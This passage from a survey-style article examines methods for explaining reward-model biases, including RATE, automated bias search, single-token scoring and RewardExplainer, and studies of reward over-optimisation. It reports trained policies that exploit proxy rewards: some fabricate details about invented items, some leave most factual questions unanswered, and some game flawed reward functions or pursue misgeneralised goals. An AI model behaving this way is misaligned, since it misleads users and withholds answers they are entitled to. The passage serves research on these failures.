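Here $w$ is the attribute, $z$ is everything the rewriter leaves unchanged, and $\xi$ is everything it may change by accident. The two rewrites share $z$, and each has a $\xi$ drawn from the same distribution. Subtracting one reward from the other therefore removes $R_\xi$ on average and leaves the effect of $w$. The researchers say the method works under these conditions, but do not claim that every rewriter meets them.

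The RATE paper's examples include a success and a probable failure, both scored with ArmoRM. In one dialogue, the original response asks what the user means by "task rabbit". The rewrite with positive sentiment explains the service instead, and the score rises from 0.077 to 0.108. Comparing the two would attribute the whole increase of 0.031 to sentiment. RATE then rewrites the positive version to be negative again. This second rewrite still explains the service and scores 0.094, so RATE attributes only 0.014 to sentiment.

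The other response lists what a degree in criminal justice is able to do for a student. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite raised it to 0.109. RATE attributes the difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites to sentiment, but the negative version is presumably also false. This accidental change in accuracy depends on the direction of the rewrite, so it violates the first assumption and does not cancel.

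On several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects than the naive method for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. This is probably too strong as a general claim, because Fein and colleagues found length biases in five reward models, in both directions, and could reduce them by editing the models. RATE also measures the effect of whatever GPT-4o adds to make an answer longer, which may differ from the padding a language model learns to produce in training.

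### Searching for biases that nobody listed

RATE still needs somebody to name the attribute. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automate this step. They call an attribute a bias if the reward model favours it and a capable language model, acting as judge, does not. For an attribute $A$, they have a language model write one version of a response with $A$ and one without, and calculate

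$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big], \qquad J(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x, y_{A=1}, y_{A=0})\big]$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge prefers the version with $A$, 0 if it prefers the other and 0.5 for a tie. The attribute is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. As in RATE, the comparison is between two rewrites, although here GPT-4o's role falls to other models and each version is only one rewrite away from the original.

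The search works like breeding:

1. Several open language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores their answers. A language model proposes attributes that are more common in high-scoring answers, without knowing that the aim is to find biases.
2. The program measures $R(A)$ and $J(A)$ for every candidate. It keeps those closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
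3. A language model proposes variations of the survivors, and the program measures these in turn.
4. At the end, three rewriters from different companies produce new pairs from unused prompts. A candidate has to pass strict significance tests on the pooled results, and the researchers then remove duplicates and anything that people would not find undesirable.

The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 20 topics, 17 candidates reached the final test, and 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

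One surprising candidate, from prompts about political opinions, was putting three spaces between words. The table shows how the search found it, with the search's own measurements.

| Step | Attribute | Reward difference, $R(A)$ | Judge's win rate, $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
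| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The line of attributes began with a single typing error in one of the sampled answers. The reward model penalises the first two attributes, so neither is a bias, and a method that stopped at the initial guesses would have missed the extra spacing. The same model also gives higher scores to answers with extra spaces on most, but not all, other topics where users want ordinary conversational text.

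A more worrying bias concerned made-up events. The search found that the reward model favoured short, unsourced quotations attributed to an official. Wang and colleagues suspected a wider tendency, so they tested their own description, which asked for specific, subtly false details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference gives about a 93% probability of preferring the version with false details, whereas the judge preferred it only 15.6% of the time. Because the search may find only a special case of a bias, people still need to read the examples and look for the general one.

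A reward model's preferences can also depend on the topic. On a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model favoured only bold type out of seven kinds of formatting. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A single measure of sensitivity, such as a flip rate over a whole dataset, would hide these differences by averaging across topics.

The definition of bias covers only disagreements between the reward model and the judge, so if both favour confident nonsense, the search will discard it as a candidate. A disagreement also doesn't establish which model is wrong. One of the 17 candidates was suggesting that a believer in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, which many people would consider good advice.

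### Scoring every one-word answer

A search like this may not find everything. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) achieved complete coverage by limiting responses to a single token. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible response, which required no rewriter or judge. The Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma models about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

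For the smallest of the ten models, with 2 billion parameters, the highest-scoring answer was "LOVE" at 4.56, and variants of "wonder", "hope" and "joy" were also near the top. Among the lowest were "killers" and "massacres", both at −9.31, but "pathologist" (−9.25) and "blacks" scored almost as low. Across the ten models, Christian and colleagues found that references to several identity groups received systematically low scores. They suggest this may be a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful content. If such words appear mostly in the offensive responses that annotators reject, the reward model may learn to penalise the words themselves.

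The rankings differed considerably between models, even between models from the same developer, so reward models are not interchangeable. The models also overvalued common tokens. With the original prompt, they distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, and a negatively worded prompt reversed this. A later study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced some differences in values between ten reward models to the language models they were built from.

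The search is exhaustive only for this prompt and this response length. With 128,000 tokens, there are more than 16 billion possible two-token responses, and the number of possible 100-token responses has more than 500 digits. Christian and colleagues therefore used an optimisation method to look for longer sequences with high and low scores, but this method does not guarantee a complete search. It is also unclear how much can be inferred about ordinary responses from the score of a single word. A low score for a group's name as the "greatest thing ever" does not establish that the model penalises a respectful paragraph about that group, but it is a good reason to test this with rewrites.

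### Training an explainer on the results of rewrites

The methods so far start from scratch for each new question. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain a particular reward model's preferences. The explainer receives a prompt, two responses, and the reward model's preference between them, based on its scores. It then writes a few "mechanisms", short descriptions of behaviour that the reward model may be rewarding, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it".

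Training has two stages. The explainer first learns to imitate mechanisms that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 response pairs. These may sound plausible without being true, so in the second stage the researchers test the explainer's own suggestions on up to 4,000 further pairs. For each mechanism $m$ they make two rewrites:

- ADD introduces or strengthens $m$ in the lower-scored response, which should raise its reward.
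- REMOVE deletes or weakens $m$ in the higher-scored response, which should lower its reward.

For each pair, the mechanisms that pass both tests form a preferred set $M^+$, and an equal number of the others form a rejected set $M^-$. The explainer then trains on these sets with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Its loss is

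$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(M^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(M^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(M^- \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(M^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt with its two responses, $\pi_\theta$ is the explainer in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is a fixed reference version and $\beta$ limits how far the two can drift apart. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again. In place of a reward, it uses how much more probable the explainer has made each set of mechanisms.

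For the evaluation, He and colleagues used 300 new response pairs and three mechanisms for each. These are the results for the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 with an explainer based on Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

| Source of the mechanisms | ADD succeeds | REMOVE succeeds | Both succeed | Preference prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% | 74.47% |
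| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% | 74.56% |
| Explainer after the first stage | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% | 73.56% |
| Explainer after both stages | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% | 91.56% |

The second stage helped. On the other two reward models, the best explainers passed both tests 41.43% of the time for one model and 45.32% for the other, compared with 35.00% and 38.11% for GPT-4o. Three training runs for one of these models gave almost the same results, so the improvement is not due to luck in training.

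The first row is not a fair test of Jiang and colleagues' method, which rewrites the responses along every attribute before reporting which ones mattered. In this comparison, GPT-4o picked three attributes from the list in advance, and its guesses were then tested. The 21.05% therefore measures how well GPT-4o can guess from a list of broad attributes.

### What counts as a failure

A 48.44% success rate means that more than half of the mechanisms failed at least one test, even though the tests are very easy in one respect. According to the appendix to *RewardExplainer*, ADD succeeds if the reward rises at all, and REMOVE succeeds if it falls at all. In one example, the user asks why waves are always on land, and the mechanism is inviting the user to specify the type of wave. Removing the invitation lowered the reward from 4.625 to 4.312. This counts as a full success, although the drop is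 less than 4% of the 8.78-point difference between the two original responses.

In another respect, the tests are strict. Before any rewriting, a language model checks that the mechanism is clearly present in the higher-scored response and absent or much weaker in the other. The procedure discards mechanisms that fail this check. The rewriter can also return nothing when a small edit is not enough. He and colleagues don't say how they count these cases, but they probably treat them as failures. The 48.44% equals 436 out of 900, and 300 pairs with three mechanisms each make 900, so the total seems to include these cases. Counting them all as failures would also explain why ADD succeeded only 27.44% of the time for the attributes in the first row, when even an irrelevant edit should raise the reward about half the time.

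He and colleagues don't report a chance level either. If irrelevant edits moved the reward up or down at random, both tests would succeed 25% of the time. A rewriter that tends to improve texts wouldn't raise this figure. If its edits raised the reward 70% of the time regardless of the instruction, ADD would succeed 70% of the time and REMOVE 30%, so both would succeed 21% of the time, assuming independence. Requiring success in both directions therefore gives some protection against the accidental corrections that RATE removes by rewriting twice.

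The explainer did much better than chance, but some of its successes are probably luck. If every true cause passed both tests and every false one passed 25% of the time, the 48.44% success rate would mean that about 31% of the mechanisms were true causes. The share would be higher if many of the failures were discarded mechanisms, because those could not have passed by luck.

### Why prediction can succeed when the causes are wrong

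The explainer's mechanisms predicted the reward model's preference 91.56% of the time, almost twice their success rate on the two rewriting tests, but the prediction test is much easier to pass. GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, receives one mechanism and the two responses in random order, and picks the response that fits the mechanism better. The prediction is correct if the reward model scored that response higher. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, or less if the judge sometimes declares a tie, which counts as an error.

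A mechanism passes if it describes something that the higher-scored response has and the other lacks. The explainer can read both responses and knows which scored higher, so it can find such a difference without knowing what the reward model responds to. Suppose the better response is correct, polite and formatted as a list, while the other is wrong, curt and a single paragraph. "Uses a list" identifies the better response every time, even if the reward model responds only to correctness. Attributing the reward to the braking when it depends on the dashboard light is the same kind of error.

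The table shows that the two measures can diverge. Jiang and colleagues' attributes and GPT-4o's mechanisms predicted preferences almost equally well, at 74.47% and 74.56%, but GPT-4o's mechanisms passed both rewriting tests far more often.

Training can also raise the explainer's success rate just by teaching it to describe real differences between the two responses, without making it better at telling which of them matter, because the procedure discards mechanisms that do not distinguish the responses. If every mechanism that passed both tests also gave a correct prediction, then 48% of GPT-4o's correctly predicting mechanisms passed (35.57 out of 74.56), compared with 53% of the trained explainer's (48.44 out of 91.56). By this rough estimate, about 8 of the 13 percentage points between their success rates come from describing real differences more reliably. The explainer may have learned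 something about the causes too, but less than the headline figures suggest.

### Using the explanations to correct the reward model

He and colleagues then looked for biases by using the explainer on 50 response pairs for each reward model. They kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference for that pair. This led to six suspected biases for RM-Mistral-7B. One was adding precise uncertainty ranges that make an answer seem more credible, such as following an estimate of 70% accuracy with "roughly 80–90% confidence". Others were padding, prestigious language and repeating the user's own details.

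To correct a bias, the researchers took pairs of responses from a human preference dataset and had GPT-4o insert the suspect feature into the rejected response. A second GPT-4o call checked that the feature was there and that the preferred response was still better in substance. Training on such pairs should teach the reward model that the feature does not make up for worse content. The researchers generated between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary pairs.

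Additional training might help regardless of what the pairs contain, so they also trained a control model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table shows the scores on two benchmarks that test resistance to superficial features.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | Control | Targeted pairs | JudgeBiasBench: original | Control | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
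| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |

On RewardHackBench, the control, which used ordinary data, accounts for most of the improvement. FsfairX's score rose by 7.62 points with targeted pairs and by 4.55 with ordinary data, which leaves 3.07 for the targeting. The evidence for the method is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where targeting added 5.28 points beyond the control for FsfairX and 4.44 for RM-Mistral. For the Skywork model, targeting added less than half a point on either benchmark. He et al. note that this model was already stronger. Without error margins, a gain that small could easily be noise.

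The general ability of the targeted versions changed little. On JudgeBench, a test of overall judgement, FsfairX gained 1.72 points, RM-Mistral lost 1.33 and Skywork lost 0.40.

The control rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but cleaner labels could still account for part of the gain. GPT-4o had checked that the preferred response was better in every targeted pair, while the ordinary pairs had no such check. He and colleagues also did not train on pairs that target familiar biases, such as length and confidence, or biases that GPT-4o suggested without an explainer. The results therefore show that targeted rewrites can help, but not that the explainer was needed to choose the targets.

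Adjusting the reward head may be a better use of such findings than retraining the model. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the weights in the reward head and selects which attributes to correct in each new dataset. Its strongest version raised the average scores of five reward models on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, outperforming two methods that retrain the model.

### Language models as rewriters and judges

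All of these methods except the single-token search depend on other language models. In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-4o wrote the first set of training examples, GPT-5.4 mini rewrote responses during training, and GPT-5 mini rewrote and judged them in the evaluation. An error in the rewriting can be mistaken for a property of the reward model.

He and colleagues checked their rewrites on 50 response pairs. Two language models rated how well each rewrite changed the mechanism and nothing else, and the average was above 9 out of 10 in both directions. One of the two was GPT-5 mini, which had written the rewrites. An example from this check suggests that the ratings are too high. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the mechanism is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scored response was muddled and described cattle as having wings. ADD put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and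 the reward rose from 0.297 to 3.031. But the edit also supplied a clear and correct answer, so the increase may have little to do with where the answer appears.

Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by using rewriters from three companies, reasoning that different models are less likely to make the same accidental changes. In their final test, an attribute had to hold up across the rewriters' separate results. RATE's second rewrite would be a useful addition to *RewardExplainer*, but it would not have helped in the cattle example, because the rewrite that made the answer direct also made it correct, and a second rewrite would probably undo both changes.

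Judges have biases of their own, and *BiasScope* (2026) searches for them automatically. It inserts known biases into responses, has the judge explain its mistakes and passes the explanations to another language model, which looks for biases that aren't already known. That model could share the judge's blind spots. Human judgement enters at only a few points in this research. For example, Wang and colleagues read through their final candidates, and He and colleagues kept only mechanisms from pairs where the reward model disagreed with a person.

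## From predicting rewards to predicting behaviour

Someone who can predict a learned function's rewards may still be unable to predict what an agent trained on them will do. In Michaud and colleagues' TwoGoals environment, a function that was wrong almost everywhere still produced good agents. A function with very few errors can also produce a bad agent, because training searches for the highest rewards, and these may occur in cases the explainee has never seen.

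### One wrong response in a thousand

Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in 1,000 ways, all equally likely before training. The learned reward function gives 999 of them rewards spread evenly between 0 and 5, and an explainee predicts each of these exactly. The last response is nonsense. The explainee expects it to get 0, but the function gives it 10. The mean error is only 0.01, and the predictions correlate with the rewards at about 0.98, far above the 0.60 of Wehner and colleagues' best network. But a model trained only to maximise this reward will learn to answer with nonsense every time.

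Regret measures the harm. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, define it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = V(\pi^\star) - V(\pi), \qquad V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r^\star(x,y)\big]$$

where $r^\star$ is the true reward and $\pi^\star$ is the policy that always picks the truly best response. Suppose the true rewards are the ones the explainee expected. The best response is then worth 5 and the nonsense is worth 0, so the trained model's regret is 5, the largest possible.

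The direction of the error matters. If the learned function had scored one response 10 points too low, training would have led away from that response to another worth almost 5.

Best-of-$N$ sampling is the easiest way to see how much optimisation it takes to find the nonsense. It draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, so it picks the nonsense whenever the sample contains it. The probability of this is $1 - 0.999^N$, which is 0.1% for one response, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. A tester who reads 20 random responses will almost certainly miss the nonsense.

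The rarer a response is, the larger the error on it can be for the same mean squared error. A mean squared error of 0.1 allows an error of 10 on one response in 1,000, or of about 32 on one in 10,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this to construct cases in which regret grows with $\sqrt{N}$ even though the mean squared error stays the same.

### When a small average error is enough

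Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove an upper limit on how far a learned reward can misjudge a policy. The difference between the policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most

$$C(\pi)\,\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}, \qquad C(\pi) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\left(\frac{p_\pi}{p_{\text{data}}}\right)^2\right]}$$

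Here MSE is the mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution, and $p_\pi/p_{\text{data}}$ is how much more often the policy produces a response than that distribution does. $C$ is 1 when the policy matches that distribution and grows as the policy moves towards responses that are rare in the data. In the example, the root mean squared error is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$.

| Share of nonsense in the policy's responses | $C$ | Upper limit on the error | Actual error |
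|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (before training) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 100% | 31.6 | 10 | 10 |

The limit also applies to regret. The policy that scores best under the learned function has regret of at most the sum of two such errors, its own and that of the truly best policy. A small average error therefore guarantees low regret if both policies stay close to the data. Otherwise, the average error must be tiny to give that guarantee. To guarantee an error below 1 on every response in the example, the mean squared error would have to be below 0.001, a hundredth of its actual value. Language allows so many more responses that no realistic average error rules out a large error on some of them.

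A cleverer learning method cannot remove the problem altogether. Lee and colleagues show that, for any method, some true reward function leads to an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{K\varepsilon} + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{K\log_2|\mathcal F|}{N}}\right)$$

where $K$ measures how rare the potentially best responses are in the data, $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the best function the method could have chosen, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of functions it chooses from, $N$ is now the number of observed rewards and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. This is a worst case, and many true reward functions would be easier.

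These results compare a learned reward with the true one and do not involve an explainee. They apply to the example because its true rewards happen to equal the explainee's predictions. Neither paper extends them to explainees in general, but Tang and colleagues' inequality still holds there, since its proof requires only two functions and two distributions. The explainee's error about a trained agent's average reward is at most $C$ times their root mean squared error on the test cases.

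The regret results don't carry over, because the agent trains on the learned function, not on the explainee's predictions. If the explainee overestimates the reward for a response, they will expect behaviour that never appears. Underestimating it, as in the example, is usually worse, because the agent will then behave in ways they didn't expect. Lee and colleagues' lower bound also assumes noisy rewards for randomly sampled responses, whereas whoever produces explanations can choose which cases to show.

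### What a penalty on change can do

Developers usually limit optimisation with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and the reference policy is $\pi_0$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

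Applied to the 1,000 responses, this formula gives the following results.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of nonsense | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 2.51 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 3.66 | 3.34 |
| 1 | 42.8% | 6.59 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 9.98 | 0.02 |

With a strong penalty, training improves the responses despite the fault. As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls below its starting point.

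Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, but it does not change a correlation. Wehner and colleagues' test is scored by correlation, so even an explainee with a perfect score could not tell whether a given penalty would lead to 3% or 43% nonsense.

Whether a penalty is enough also depends on how large the rarest errors are. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% of all responses produces a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Doing the same for a one-in-a-trillion response produces about 0.22, less than three times as much. If the rarer response has a far larger error, the extra reward easily outweighs the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. When errors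 are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. The reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed, but the paper warns that future sources of reward may not be.

### Over-optimisation in trained language models

To observe over-optimisation, researchers use a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, train a smaller proxy on its preferences, and then optimise the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the early finding that, in this setup, the gold score rises for a while and then often falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports over-optimisation in direct preference optimisation and in methods that select among finished responses.

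*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether fresh preference data solves the problem. They trained a small language model for four rounds, each time collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses and retraining the reward model. In the first round, the average gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds it stayed positive at high divergence. Keeping the data from all rounds worked best, but gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

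Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report a milder version of this effect in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained Qwen and Llama models of one to two billion parameters against proxies from both families. Between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in gold reward. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty. Their penalty weight was 50 times that of Wolf and colleagues, though the two studies also used different models and reward scales.

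The two proxies had the same accuracy, 79.8%, on preference pairs they had not seen, but the policies trained on them developed opposite habits. The researchers measured these habits with ordinary factual questions and with questions about roughly 300 invented studies, laws, towns and similar items.

| Policy | Proxy reward model | Gain without gold support | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented items given made-up details |
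|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

An average over held-out pairs could not have revealed this difference. Eight kinds of deletion, each removing one feature such as formatting or a closing summary, accounted for only 6 to 30% of the growth in unsupported reward. Adding an estimate for length raised that share to about half at most. The gold standard is the average of two reward models, so "unsupported" means unsupported by those two. However, judges from an unrelated model family agreed with the gold standard on about 86% of test pairs.

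### Forecasting the change from the reward

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used 54 training runs to test how well an auditor who knows exactly how a reward model responds to each feature can forecast the effects of training. They altered a reward model so that features such as headers or list markers earned more or less reward, fixed their forecasts, and then trained policies on each altered version.

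One forecast used counterfactual prices. The price of a feature is the average drop in score when someone deletes the feature and leaves everything else in place, much like what the rewriting methods in the previous section measure. The other forecast used samples from the current policy, scored by the old and new reward models:

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f_k, \Delta r)\big]$$

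Here $f_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in a response, $s_k$ is its average over the policy's responses, $\Delta r$ is the change in reward, and $\kappa$ is a fitted constant that measures how far training moves the policy. If responses with more headers than usual for their prompt also gain more reward than usual, the policy will write more headers.

Two of the eight altered models made responses grow out of control, and the researchers excluded these two under a rule set in advance. For the other six, both forecasts got the direction right in all 20 cases where the forecast was consistent across starting policies. The covariance predicted the size of the changes better, explaining 82% of the changes in behaviour after 200 steps, compared with 50% for prices. The difference came from response length, where the covariance explained 84% and prices 7%. When headers earn more reward, so do the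 long responses that tend to contain them, and deleting headers from a response does not reveal this.

Deleting one feature at a time can also understate the features' combined effect. In the original reward model, removing headers and bold type lowered the reward by 0.174 standard deviations and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028, but removing all three lowered it by 0.485. The separate effects add up to 0.202, less than half the combined effect.

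Even the better forecast was reliable only early in training. Its ranking of the six altered models by how much unsupported reward they produced had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking over steps 20 to 30. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, so the order had largely reversed. This reversal is not inevitable, since the predicted order for three real upgrades to the reward model still held at step 200. But it shows that knowing the reward function at the start is not enough to predict the outcome of training.

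The starting policy also matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly, if the model gives nearly equal rewards to the responses the policy is likely to produce. A reward model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's likely responses but nearly equal rewards to another's, so the best reward model for training one policy can be a poor choice for another.

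### Agents that pursue something else

So far, the trained agent has at least moved in the direction the reward favours. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people are wrong to assume the agent itself aims for reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

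Turner's example is an agent that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a human rewards it by pressing a button. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as grabbing rubbish that appears in the middle of the camera image. The agent may later learn that the button causes reward. It could then press the button itself, but it has no particular reason to, because training has strengthened computations about rubbish and none about obtaining reward. Turner concludes that reward is unlikely to be a trained agent's main aim, and that a reward function works as a schedule of reinforcement rather than as a measure of how good outcomes are.

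One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours agents that go to red objects. Another objection is that theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions do not hold for real agents, which cannot try every action in every situation.

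Turner limits the claim in several ways. A note added in 2023 restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as the PPO algorithm often used to train chat assistants, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the environment. He expects some agents to care about reward as a weaker, secondary aim. He also allows that training on many unrelated tasks could strengthen reward-seeking, since reward may be the main thing the tasks share, and says he has not analysed agents that start as pretrained language models. These last two points matter a great deal for chat assistants, which are pretrained and then trained on a wide range of tasks. The reply about selection also leaves a reward optimiser possible, because training that cannot distinguish one from an agent that likes red objects does not rule it out.

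Experiments support the narrower claim that an agent may pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a platform game in which the reward was a coin at the far right of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Someone who knew the reward function perfectly would have predicted that the agents would fetch the coin.

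*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from a lack of skill. An agent that falls into a pit in a new level lacks skill, while one that skilfully runs past the coin has learned the wrong goal. More skill fixes the first problem but can make the second worse.

Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training levels reduce goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents to keep expected regret low in the environments where it would be highest. It proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when training approximately achieves this worst-case objective. In gridworld tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find a policy that met this objective.

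These agents are small and learned simple games from scratch, so they don't show what a large language model would pursue. But even in language models, the final policy is not simply the one that best balances reward and penalty. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues raised the reward for formatting, a fourfold increase in $\beta$ should in theory have cut the eventual response to a quarter, but the response fell only to about half, from 7.4 to 3.9.

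### Using explanations to anticipate behaviour

An auditor can choose which cases to explain from those that training is likely to find. In the example with 1,000 responses, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing the nonsense, and sorting the sample by learned reward would put the nonsense at the top. For rarer faults, the auditor could train a trial policy on the reward function and study the responses it learns to produce more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and such a search should find faults of this kind quickly.

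The search has to be repeated as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a consequence of this drift, and corrects the reward model for the current policy's responses without collecting new data. Explanations can also go out of date as the policy changes. In one of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, cutting the reward for formatting created an incentive that had changed sign by step 400, so an explanation based on the policy's earlier responses would have given the wrong sign for that incentive.

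When an agent behaves badly, comparing the learned reward function with the trained policy helps show which of the two caused the problem. If the agent runs past a coin although the learned function still rewards collecting it, the problem is in the policy, and an explanation of the reward function alone would not reveal it.

Developers can also use explanations to test for specific errors before training. On responses from the two untrained policies, Wang, Du and colleagues' Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. A developer who checked this would have had good reason to expect the fabrication that followed. Both proxies also rewarded answers about equally whether or not they followed a user's wrong suggestion, but training left that tendency almost unchanged. Faults that earn extra reward therefore seem more urgent than faults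 the function merely fails to penalise.

A training run is still needed to confirm that correcting such a fault worked, because He and colleagues' corrected reward models improved on benchmarks that do not measure what a trained policy writes. A check that finds nothing rules out only the error it tested for, on the responses it used. For example, one check found that the Llama proxy gave invented details no advantage in the untrained Qwen policy's responses, but it did not reveal that policies trained on the proxy would stop answering most factual questions.
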